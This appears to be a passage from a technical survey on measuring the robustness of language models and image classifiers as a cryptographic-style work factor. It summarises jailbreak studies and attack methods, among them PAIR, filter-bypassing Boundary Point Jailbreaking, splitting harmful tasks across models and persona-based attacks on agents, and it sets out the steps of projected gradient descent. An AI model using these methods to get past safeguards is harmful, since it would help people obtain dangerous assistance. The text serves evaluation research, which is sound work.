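The jailbreak tax on the Llama models ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. It was highest for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Filling the prompt with examples of a chatbot answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only slightly, but it got the 70-billion-parameter model to answer fewer than 20 percent of the biosecurity questions. PAIR made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer over 99 percent of the reworded problems, and the jailbreaks tested on that model reduced its accuracy by up to 26 percent.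 How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. Reversing the safety training restored most of the accuracy, so the training did not cause the loss.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about the same for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite for Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks on five harmless multiple-choice biology benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and 19 of them encode the request. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

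Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7 percent when it could think for as long as possible. Stronger models lose less partly because they can read codes that Haiku 4.5 can't. The best attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for text that gets a request past the developer's filters when placed before the request. Opus 4.6 lost about 2 percent of its accuracy under this attack, which got 92 to 100 percent of harmful test prompts past the filter on the three models that have one.

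The two results may be compatible, because the 28 jailbreaks did not include PAIR or any other attack that has a second model rewrite the request. Rewriting a question may remove information that even a very capable model can't restore. Multiple-choice tests also understate the damage somewhat, since a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models, and most of their jailbreaks would not get past current filters. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the evidence supports this advice for single questions.

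Even a high tax adds few bits to the work factor if the attacker can recognise a right answer and make repeated independent attempts. A tax of 92 percent requires about 12 times as many attempts, which adds 3.6 bits. A tax of 33.1 percent adds 0.6 bits, and one of 7.7 percent adds 0.1. The tax is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who can't tell which answers are right.

### Harm without a forbidden reply

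An attacker may also get harmful help without any reply that a tester would call a break. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a weak model to split a harmful task into questions, puts each question to a strong model, and has the weak model assemble the answers. The attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the strong model because each question is harmless on its own. Compared with asking directly, the method helped attackers modestly on cyber questions and more on biology questions.

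*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a variation in which the weak model writes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one. The strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. Weak models succeeded at writing malicious Python scripts more often this way than either weak or strong models did alone.

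This removes the main advantage of the cryptographers' game, which is that a scheme that resists the easiest attack also resists the harder ones. A language model could refuse every forbidden request and still help someone cause harm. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) therefore argues that evaluators should consider what an attacker can infer from a model's answers, instead of whether any single answer is dangerous.

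Cryptography has a similar definition, called semantic security. Bellare and Rogaway describe it as requiring that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker could compute just as easily without the ciphertext. By analogy, a language model would count as broken if an attacker did better at a harmful task with the model than without it.

Encryption can aim to reveal nothing to an eavesdropper except the message's length, but a chatbot has to answer harmless questions from everyone. Some of those answers will be useful to someone with bad intentions, and Glukhov and colleagues conclude that any proper defence will make the model less useful to honest users. By this standard, a few ordinary questions are enough to break almost any capable model. A work factor based on forbidden replies is more informative about the safeguards, but it doesn't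 cover tasks that an attacker has split into harmless questions.

### How judging errors change the number

Tests like FAR.AI's produce too many replies for people to read, so an automated judge decides which ones count. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each reply on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success if all three scores were high enough.

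To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. The judge wrongly accepted 2.3 percent of the replies that people considered failures (8 of 354) and missed 23.6 percent of those they considered successes (58 of 246). If a jailbreak really works on a share p of requests, a judge with these error rates will on average report a share of

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

Because the scoring misses some successes, a jailbreak that works on 75 percent of requests will score about 58 percent and fail the test for universality, which has a threshold of 75 percent. To score 75 percent on average, it has to work on about 98 percent of requests.

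The effect is largest in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67 percent on average, below the threshold. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it can't be the whole reason, since ten jailbreaks passed the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3.

False positives matter most when the break event is a single forbidden reply and the model is strong. If the judge accepts 2.3 percent of failed attempts, it will report a success about once in 44 attempts even for a model that never produces a forbidden reply. No model could then show a work factor above about 5.5 bits. In a random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, the judge counted two as successes, which would imply a work factor of about 50 attempts, but the final human labels had no successes. Human labelers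 had at first marked five other replies as successes, and reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts reversed all five.

These error rates are uncertain. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of the 600 replies so that the judge had accepted half of those 400. In ordinary testing, where the judge accepts a much smaller share, its false-positive rate is probably lower and its false-negative rate higher. Timm and colleagues also rechecked only the replies on which the judge and the people disagreed. This recheck could only lower the error rates, which fell from 2.9 and 28.5 percent.

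### What a definition has to state

A break event for a classifier or a language model needs at least these parts:

- the inputs or requests on which the attacker has to succeed, who chooses them, and how the model handles them when nobody is attacking it
- the output that counts, such as any wrong label or a particular one, or a reply that is specific, relevant and correct
- the share of inputs on which a single attack has to work, and the number of attempts at each
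- whether the attacker may combine several replies or use other models
- who or what judges the output, and how often the judge is wrong in each direction

A chatbot might count as broken once an attacker produces one prompt template that gets specific, relevant and correct help with at least 54 of 72 biology requests the attacker has not seen. The template would get one attempt at each request, and each reply would have to be harmful on its own. Experts would check every reply the automated judge accepts and a random sample of those it rejects.

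## How are attacker work and chance of success combined into one number?

Once an evaluator has settled on a break event, any attack still has two figures: the work T that it takes and the probability ε that it succeeds. Cryptographers usually combine them by dividing one by the other and taking the lowest result over all attacks:

bits of security = minimum over attacks of log2(T/ε)

An attack that takes 2^40 operations and succeeds with probability 2^-40 counts as 80 bits of security, the same as an attack that takes 2^80 operations and always succeeds. An ideal cipher with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of security however long the attacker searches, because T guesses succeed with probability T/2^128.

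The rule divides work by the chance of success because an attacker can repeat an attack that rarely works. Running the 2^40-operation attack 2^40 times takes 2^80 operations and produces one success on average. The chance of at least one success is then about 63 percent, and raising it to 99 percent takes 4.6 times as many runs, or 2.2 more bits. This argument assumes that each run has an independent chance of success and that the attacker can recognise a success, as someone searching for a key can. The rule also needs a value for T, in whatever unit, and the success probabilities that Evans and Carlini compared don't come with one.

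### Telling two cases apart

In many cryptographic games, the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, such as whether a challenger encrypted the left or the right message. For these games, cryptographers replace ε with the attacker's advantage, a = 2P − 1, where P is the probability of a right answer. Lee's 2024 paper *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* describes log2(T/ε) as the most common definition of bit security and explains why it goes wrong in these games.

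Lee gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. The attacker sees a string and must decide whether it came from the generator or a truly random source. For every generator with a 128-bit seed, there is a very simple test with an advantage of about 2^-64, although nobody may know which test it is. If the test takes 2^7 operations, the rule gives the generator 71 bits of security. Even the best possible generator gets this rating, although finding its seed would take 2^128 trials.

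The rule goes wrong because the attacker can't tell which answers are right, so they have to run the test many times and take a majority vote. After N runs, the right answers outnumber the wrong ones by aN on average, but luck moves this margin by about √N. The margin exceeds this random variation only once N reaches about 1/a². With an advantage of 2^-64, the attacker needs 2^128 runs instead of 2^64. That takes about 2^135 operations, which is no better than trying every seed. Some cryptographers already used log2(T/a²) for games like this, but according to Lee they often did so without a satisfactory reason.

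An attacker questioning a jailbroken chatbot can have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55 percent of the time, and the attacker cannot check the answers. A majority vote needs about 540 answers to be right 99 percent of the time, far more than the ten or so obtained by dividing one answer by the advantage of 0.1. The figure of 540 also assumes that errors are independent. If the chatbot is consistently wrong about a question, the vote will be wrong too.

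### Three other definitions

Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, proposed a definition in which the attacker may admit failure instead of guessing. If the attacker answers correctly with probability r and incorrectly with probability w, and otherwise says "don't know", the definition is

bits of security = minimum over attacks of log2(T/A), where A = (r − w)² / (r + w).

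For an attacker who always answers, r + w is 1 and A is a². An attacker with the same r − w who knows when to stay silent has a higher A. Suppose one attacker always answers and is right slightly more often than wrong, with r − w = 2^-20. Another answers only once in 2^20 runs but is then always right, which gives the same r − w. A is 2^-40 for the first attacker and 2^-20 for the second, a difference of 20 bits. The second attacker needs only about 2^20 runs to get an answer, while the first needs a vote over about 2^40.

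The change also affects how much numerical precision some encryption schemes need. These schemes draw random numbers from distributions that a computer can only approximate, and the conventional rule seemed to require very precise approximations when the attacker has to tell two cases apart. Micciancio and Walter used their definition to show that ordinary 53-bit floating-point numbers can be enough for 100 bits of security.

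In 2021 Watanabe and Yasunaga, in *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, objected that this definition had no clear practical meaning. They defined bit security by the total cost of winning nearly every time:

bits of security = minimum over attacks of log2(N × T),

where N is the number of runs needed to win with a high probability, such as 0.99. In a search game, where the attacker has to find something such as a key, N is about 4.6/ε. In a decision game, where the attacker has to tell two cases apart, N is roughly 1/D, with

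D = −2 ln Σ √(p₀(x) × p₁(x)).

Here p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the probabilities that the attacker gives answer x in the two cases, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the attacker gives each answer with the same probability in both cases, D is zero and no number of runs can distinguish them. If both answers are common, D is roughly proportional to a². But if the attacker answers "0" with a small probability a in one case and never in the other, D is about a, because a single "0" identifies the case.

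Lee's own definition measures the cost of demonstrating that an attacker has any advantage at all. An observer sees only a list of wins and losses and has to decide whether they come from the attacker or from a dummy who ignores everything the challenger sends. If the attacker wins with probability P and the best dummy with the same resources wins with probability P₀, then

bits of security = minimum over attacks of log2(T/H²), where H² = 1 − √(P × P₀) − √((1 − P)(1 − P₀)).

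The number of games the observer has to watch is roughly proportional to 1/H², where H is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

The table compares the four definitions for small ε and a, when the attacker always answers. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of each entry.

| Definition | Finding a key with probability ε | Telling two cases apart with advantage a |
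|---|---|---|
| Conventional | T/ε | T/a |
| Micciancio and Walter | T/ε | T/a² |
| Watanabe and Yasunaga, at 99 percent | 4.6 T/ε | at most 7.8 T/a² |
| Lee | 2 T/ε | 8 T/a² |

The three newer definitions differ from one another by only a few bits here. Using a instead of a² matters far more, because it can halve the number of bits.

Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, proved that for every decision game the definitions of Micciancio and Walter and of Watanabe and Yasunaga differ by at most a constant number of bits. Watanabe and Yasunaga's 2023 proof of this had a gap. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu also warn against estimating Watanabe and Yasunaga's figure from the most obvious attacker, who always picks the more likely case, because in some games this gives twice the correct number of bits.

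Their theorem doesn't cover Lee's definition, which counts only how often the attacker wins. In a single run, that definition therefore doesn't distinguish the attacker who usually stays silent from the one who always guesses, once the silent one has to guess as well. The silent attacker benefits from knowing when it is right only if it runs many times within one game, as in some of Lee's proofs.

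Lee criticises both earlier definitions for classifying games by the length of the secret. Suppose the attacker has to guess a coin flip and gets no information about it. Under those definitions, this is a decision game with infinite security. If the challenger lengthens the secret with many random bits that play no part in the game, it becomes a search game with only a few bits of security, although the attacker still only has to guess the coin flip. Lee's definition gives infinite security in both cases.

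The dummy is also useful in machine learning, where it can represent an attack that scores only through the judge's mistakes. FAR.AI's judge accepted 2.3 percent of failed replies. If the dummy scores at that rate and a real attack scores 3 percent of the time, Lee's bounds imply that an observer needs between about 5,000 and 16,000 attempts to tell them apart with 99 percent reliability. With a judge that never accepted a failed reply, about 130 attempts would be enough.

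### Cost per successful jailbreak

Researchers have started to divide work by success rate for language models too. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before each reply. To take account of the attacker's effort, they also report

cost per success = average budget per request / ASR.

The combined number is the average budget per request divided by the attack success rate (ASR). This equals the total effort spent on a list of requests divided by the number of requests that the attack broke. It is the conventional T/ε, with the average budget as T and the ASR as ε. The budget is measured in whatever unit suits the attack, such as conversation turns or separate attempts.

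Miah and colleagues then divide the result by the cost for the same model without the defence. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the defence multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122 (an increase of 1.6 to 6.9 bits), depending on which of seven attacks they used. The highest figure is for ICON, an attack that hides the request inside an authoritative-looking document. That figure is very uncertain because ICON succeeded on only 2 of the 120 requests, an ASR of 1.7 percent. One more success would have reduced the multiplier to about 81.

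A more basic problem is that the formula can give the same result for chatbots that fail in different ways. Imagine a leaky chatbot, on which every attempt at any request has an independent 1 percent chance of success, and a patchy chatbot, on which 1 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do. If a tester tries each request once, both have an ASR of 1 percent and require 100 attempts per success, or 6.6 bits.

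If an attacker wants help with one particular request, about 460 attempts give a 99 percent chance of success on the leaky chatbot, while on the patchy one there is a 99 percent chance that the request will never work. An attacker who needs answers to 72 different requests can get them all from the leaky chatbot in about 7,200 attempts on average, but will almost certainly never get them all from the patchy one. An attacker who would accept any forbidden reply needs about 100 attempts on either chatbot, and can then repeat the successful request on the patchy one as often as they like.

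A tester can expose the difference by allowing more attempts at each request and stopping when one succeeds.

| Maximum attempts per request | Leaky: requests broken | Leaky: cost per success | Patchy: requests broken | Patchy: cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 100 | 1% | 991 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 1% | 9,901 |
| 460 | 99% | 100 | 1% | 45,541 |

The work per success on the leaky chatbot is the same at any limit on attempts, but on the patchy chatbot it grows almost in proportion to the limit, because nearly all of the extra attempts go to requests that can't succeed. Work per success therefore means little without the limit, and ideally a tester would report it for at least two limits.

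### Keeping the target fixed

Most of the cryptographic definitions don't distinguish between the two chatbots either. The conventional rule, Micciancio and Walter's definition and Lee's definition all use the probability of success in a single game, which is 1 percent for both chatbots if each game starts with a newly drawn request. Watanabe and Yasunaga count repeated runs, but their search game draws a new target for every run and the attacker needs to win only once, so both chatbots would take about 460 runs, or 8.8 bits.

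Their decision game, by contrast, keeps the same secret from one run to the next. In the equivalent game for a chatbot, the challenger draws one request at random, and the attacker has to break that request with probability 0.99, using as many attempts as necessary. The leaky chatbot still has a work factor of 8.8 bits, but the patchy chatbot has an infinite one, because the attacker's chance of success never rises above 1 percent. A full list of (T, ε) pairs for a fixed request would also show the difference, since at 460 attempts ε is 0.99 for the leaky chatbot and 0.01 for the patchy one.

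This distinction hardly matters for some cryptographic problems. On the elliptic curve P-256, for example, breaking a public key Q = kP means finding k. Suppose a program can do this for only 1 percent of points. The attacker can pick a random number s, add sP to Q, and run the program on the result. The new point is equally likely to be any point on the curve, so the program has a 1 percent chance of finding k + s, and subtracting s then gives k. A program that is patchy for individual points is therefore leaky for an attacker who randomizes them this way, and trying new values of s gives k after about 100 tries on average, whichever point the attacker started with.

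Nobody knows how to do this reliably with a request to a chatbot. Rewording a request is the closest equivalent, but the chatbot may refuse every version for the same reason.

### Repeated attempts on real models

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent chatbots many randomly altered copies of each harmful request. The share of requests for which at least one copy worked kept rising with the number of copies, roughly following a power law.

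Neither imaginary chatbot would produce this pattern. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains the power law by differences in difficulty between requests. Each request may have its own fixed chance of success, but for some requests that chance is extremely small, and these make up a growing share of the requests still unbroken.

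In the simplest case, a chatbot's requests have success chances p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that k attempts at a request all fail is (1 − p)^k, which averages to 1/(k + 1) across requests. About 9 percent of requests have therefore still not succeeded after 10 attempts, 1 percent after 99 and 0.1 percent after 999. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts, whereas it would take a fixed number of extra attempts if every request had the same chance of success.

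This makes the average work a poor summary. In the example, half the requests succeed at the first attempt, but the average number of attempts per request is infinite because a few requests have a chance of success very close to zero. A chatbot's safeguards could therefore have an infinite average work factor and still be nearly useless. The work needed to break a given share of requests is more informative. Here one attempt breaks 50 percent and 99 attempts break 99 percent.

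Miah and colleagues provide some data on how success grows with the number of attempts. They ran AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that finds its own jailbreak strategies, on two models with and without their training, and recorded the share of requests on which it succeeded within 3, 5 and 10 attempts. The last column gives the share expected within 10 attempts if the attack had the same chance of success on every request and every attempt, calculated from the result for 3 attempts.

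| Model | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| The same with TRACE training | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| The same with TRACE training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 18.1% |

On the untrained Llama model, 11 of the 120 requests failed in all ten attempts, while a constant chance of success would leave about 3, so some requests were evidently harder than others. The trained models are closer to the leaky chatbot, with success still growing at about the rate a constant chance would give. This suggests that the low ASR after three attempts is partly due to stopping early. However, the numbers are small. AutoDAN-Turbo broke only 7 requests on the trained Qwen model in three attempts. Ten attempts also can't show whether the 83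 percent of requests that still failed on that model would ever succeed.

### Time to the first jailbreak

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends before every patient has died or recovered. They use survival analysis, which can include patients whose outcome is still unknown. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to jailbreaks of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser. Instead of time, it measures how many strategies an attacker tries before one works.

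For each harmful task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote up to ten strategies, each with a harmless-looking persona and a plan that split the task into steps. A second model played the persona for up to ten turns per strategy and changed its approach whenever the agent refused. A strategy succeeded if the agent completed every step. The researchers used 44 tasks in four wordings each, for a total of 176 prompts, and stopped testing a prompt after the first success.

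They then plotted a discovery curve, which gives the share of prompts broken within s strategies. They also used the hazard, the chance that strategy s succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The hazard would be 1 percent at every attempt on the leaky chatbot, but on the patchy chatbot it would be 1 percent at the first attempt and zero after that.

The attack succeeded on about 85 percent of prompts for Qwen3-Next, 68 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 44 percent for GPT-5.1 and 29 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over prompts with and without hints about which tools to use. Ten strategies were enough to break at least half of the prompts for the first three models. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the work factor for breaking half could only be stated as "more than ten strategies with this attack", which gives no information about what a better attack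 would need.

Talokar and colleagues summarise each discovery curve by adding up its values from the first strategy to the last. The sum, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, is higher when an attacker breaks more prompts or breaks them sooner. It can differ between two models with the same final ASR, but it still reduces a curve to one number, so different curves can get the same score. With a limit of ten strategies, a model scores 1.0 if 10 percent of prompts break on the first strategy and the rest never break. A model on which every strategy has a 1.9 percent chance of breaking each prompt also scores 1.0, even though an attacker who kept going would eventually break every prompt.

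The hazard makes it easier to compare conditions in bits. If a change halves the hazard at every step, an attacker needs about twice as many strategies, which adds one bit when successes are rare. The researchers estimated how the language of the attack changed the hazard relative to English, allowing each task its own difficulty. On Qwen3-Next, attacking in Telugu multiplied the hazard by between 0.44 and 0.74, which adds roughly 0.4 to 1.2 bits. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacking in Urdu multiplied it by between 1.18 and 2.08, which removes roughly 0.2 to 1.1 bits.

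The extra work in Telugu seems to come from Qwen3-Next's errors rather than from better safeguards. In the transcripts, the model often used the right tools badly, so its output did not achieve what the attacker wanted. A more capable version could lose that protection without any change to its safeguards.

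## Is robustness a limit on how far the input may change or on how hard the attacker must work?

Researchers who test image classifiers usually report robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget, such as 70 percent at δ = 8/255, without saying how much work the attacks took.

The budget δ and the work T are different kinds of quantity. δ belongs to the rules of the game, because it fixes which altered pictures count, and changing it changes the break event. T is what an attacker spends to find one of those pictures. Robust accuracy depends on both:

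R(δ, T) is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which an attacker who does at most T units of work finds no version within distance δ that the classifier mislabels.

A classifier's robustness can be stated as the share of pictures it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one by at most δ and do at most T work. At δ = 0 this share is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as δ or T grows. With unlimited T, it is the share of pictures that have no adversarial example within δ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes two standard measures, neither of which includes T. One is accuracy on the worst input within a fixed δ, and the other is the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example. A work factor would instead fix δ and the share of pictures the attacker must get misclassified,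 and report the T required.

The limit on how many tagged messages a CBC-MAC attacker may see is a rough counterpart to δ, since the guarantee of Bellare and colleagues no longer holds once the attacker exceeds it. A bank can enforce that limit by changing its key after a set number of messages, but the owner of a classifier cannot enforce δ, because the classifier receives only the altered picture and not the original.

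### Searching with gradients

A picture in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. With δ = 8/255, the attacker may move each number up or down by as much as 8. That allows up to 17^3072 versions of one picture, or about 2^12,557. As with the substitution cipher, this count has little to do with the work needed, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate a useful direction for all 3,072 numbers at once. The standard method is called projected gradient descent:

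1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the classifier and calculate the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability it gives that label.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each of the 3,072 numbers increased.
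4. Raise every number with a positive gradient by a small step η, and lower every number with a negative one by the same amount.
5. Pull back any number that has moved more than 8 from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from the second step until the label changes or the steps run out.

In symbols, each round computes

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + η × sign(gradient of the loss at x_k)),

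where Π is the correction in the fifth step. If η is 2 and a colour value of 100 always has a positive gradient, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stays there. A search can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, so attackers often restart it from another random point.

### What more steps achieve

The usual test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are gradient searches that begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help. AutoAttack uses up to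 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image. If each step or query counts as one operation, that is about 12.8 bits of work.

Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers without random components, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The exception was a 2019 defence called local linearization, whose developers had used a much longer attack. This defence gives a rough picture of how robust accuracy falls as the attacker does more work at δ = 8/255.

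| Attack | Operations per picture | Bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 86.28% |
| One gradient search | 100 | 6.6 | 55.70% |
| AutoAttack | 6,900 | 12.8 | 52.84% |
| The developers' attack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps | 36,000 | 15.1 | 52.81% |

The first 100 steps broke 31 percent of all the pictures, and the rest of AutoAttack broke another 3 percent. Five times as many operations changed the result by only 0.03 percentage points. These are different attacks, so the table isn't a true curve for any one of them, but other classifiers show a similar pattern. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, a single 100-step search came within 0.7 to 4.1 points of the full AutoAttack result.

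Carlini and colleagues likewise found that gradient attacks at this budget generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defence needed a million. They advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. In their view, few reasonable sets of assumptions would allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000; *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) had said there were none. That argument is a good reason not to limit attackers to 2^10 steps, but it isn't an objection to limits on work in general, and a limit of 2^80 steps would be reasonable.

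Choosing the right attack can matter far more than running it for longer. On one classifier, a 100-step search using the usual loss left robust accuracy at 89.48 percent, while AutoAttack's other gradient search reduced it to zero. The usual loss can fail when a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, because the gradient is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero. More steps don't help if the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. In its basic form it is

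−(score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the classifier look much more certain but leaves this ratio unchanged.

### Is there anything between cheap and impossible?

These results suggest that most pictures either can be attacked successfully with little computation or resist every known attack. If so, a work factor would add little to that distinction, since nearly every picture would need either about 2^13 operations or more than anyone has managed.

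The figures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, mostly fit this. The leaderboard lists each classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy recorded under any attack. In April 2026 the two figures were equal for 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at δ = 8/255, and they differed by at most 0.13 points for another 11. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest classifier on it dated from 2024, so the April figures are still fairly current.

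The top classifier labels 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71 percent under attack. AutoAttack therefore causes errors on about 21 percent of the pictures the classifier labels correctly when unaltered, and no recorded attack causes errors on the other 79 percent. The work factor is at most about 13 bits if a break means causing errors on a fifth of these pictures, but if it means causing errors on half of them, no known attack achieves it, however much computation it uses.

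However, equal figures are weak evidence, because they may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack. The gap was larger for the other five classifiers. One with a component called a neural ODE fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when attackers reused adversarial examples made for the model it was based on. Two versions of a defence called MeanSparse lost 2 to 3 points to gradient searches adapted to it. In these three cases, the attacks were more effective because they suited the classifiers better. More work seemed to matter for a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent, mainly after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

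On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a newer attack called MALT reduced the top classifier's robust accuracy only from 42.67 to 42.66 percent, according to RobustBench.

The clearest evidence comes from a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Researchers proved that 32.24 percent of pictures have no adversarial example within the budget, and the classifier still got 32.64 percent right under AutoAttack. A harder search could therefore find adversarial examples for at most another 0.4 percent of pictures. But this classifier gets only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures right, and more accurate ones may behave differently.

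A likely explanation is that each picture has some distance r to the nearest version that the classifier mislabels. If δ is smaller than r, no amount of work will produce an adversarial example. If δ is larger, a gradient search usually finds one quickly. Robust accuracy then mostly counts the pictures with r greater than δ, so it measures distance. With a cipher, the right key always exists and the chance of finding it rises steadily with the number of guesses, so there is no such threshold.

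A work factor makes more sense when the attacker doesn't have the weights. A well-known classifier trained on adversarial examples kept 53.10 percent robust accuracy after 5,000 queries from Square Attack alone, but only 44.04 percent under the full AutoAttack. So about 9 percent of the pictures had adversarial examples that Square Attack didn't find in 5,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without gradients often take orders of magnitude more queries, and that more than 100,000 is not abnormal.

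### Attackers who ignore the budget

Real attackers may have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

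Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually changes many of the values by a lot.

To show how much the rules matter, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the strongest defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, requiring only that the digit stay readable. When they altered just the background, the classifier got every digit wrong. Drawing a line at a random angle across the picture needed no access to the weights and took a median of six queries to cause an error, which is a work factor of 2.6 bits for breaking half the pictures. Two years later, AutoAttack still left the same defence with 88.50 percent robust accuracy under the usual rules, which limit the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

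An attacker who can choose the picture can also wait for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Training for robustness tends to make this attack easier. Bunzel reports that on CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier on RobustBench mislabels 5.2 percent of unaltered pictures, while the 98 defended ones mislabel an average of 12.5 percent. Part of that difference comes from the choice of network, but Bunzel still found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 points relative to undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

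Carlini and colleagues accept that small-change rules are highly limited and don't match real threats. They defend the rules because they are precise, and because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A low robust accuracy is therefore more informative than a high one. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, had helped introduce the small-change rules as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other attacks, but by 2018 they didn't seem to.

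### No natural budget for language models

A jailbreak usually has no original input from which to measure a distance. A chatbot user can type any text within the length limit, and often the text does not have to look normal to anyone else. This is closest to the least restricted case in Gilmer and colleagues' classification, in which the attacker may submit any input.

The definition of robustness for an image classifier needs a limit δ on how far the input may change, because an attacker could otherwise just swap in a picture of another class. The definition for a chatbot needs no such limit, because only a harmful reply counts as a break. If an attacker replaces a question about poison with one about bread, the chatbot will answer, but the attack will have failed.

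Without δ, the attacker's effort is the main thing left to measure. Intermediate difficulty also seems to be more common among requests to language models than among images given to classifiers. The power law Hughes and colleagues found shows no sign of the early plateau that gradient attacks reach on CIFAR-10. But the attacker in their experiments could only send prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

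### Putting a price on changes

In some applications, changing the input costs money. Gilmer and colleagues observe that even an unreliable malware detector may be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to alter. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) develops this idea for data in tables, such as records of payments or loan applications. It replaces the distance between the original input x and the changed input x′ with a cost c(x, x′), the total price of the changed entries. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x′ and c(x, x′) is within the attacker's budget.

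The prices don't have to behave like distances. Raising an entry may cost more than lowering it, and some changes get steadily harder. In one example, a loan applicant pays $10,000 each time they halve the gap between their credit score and a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

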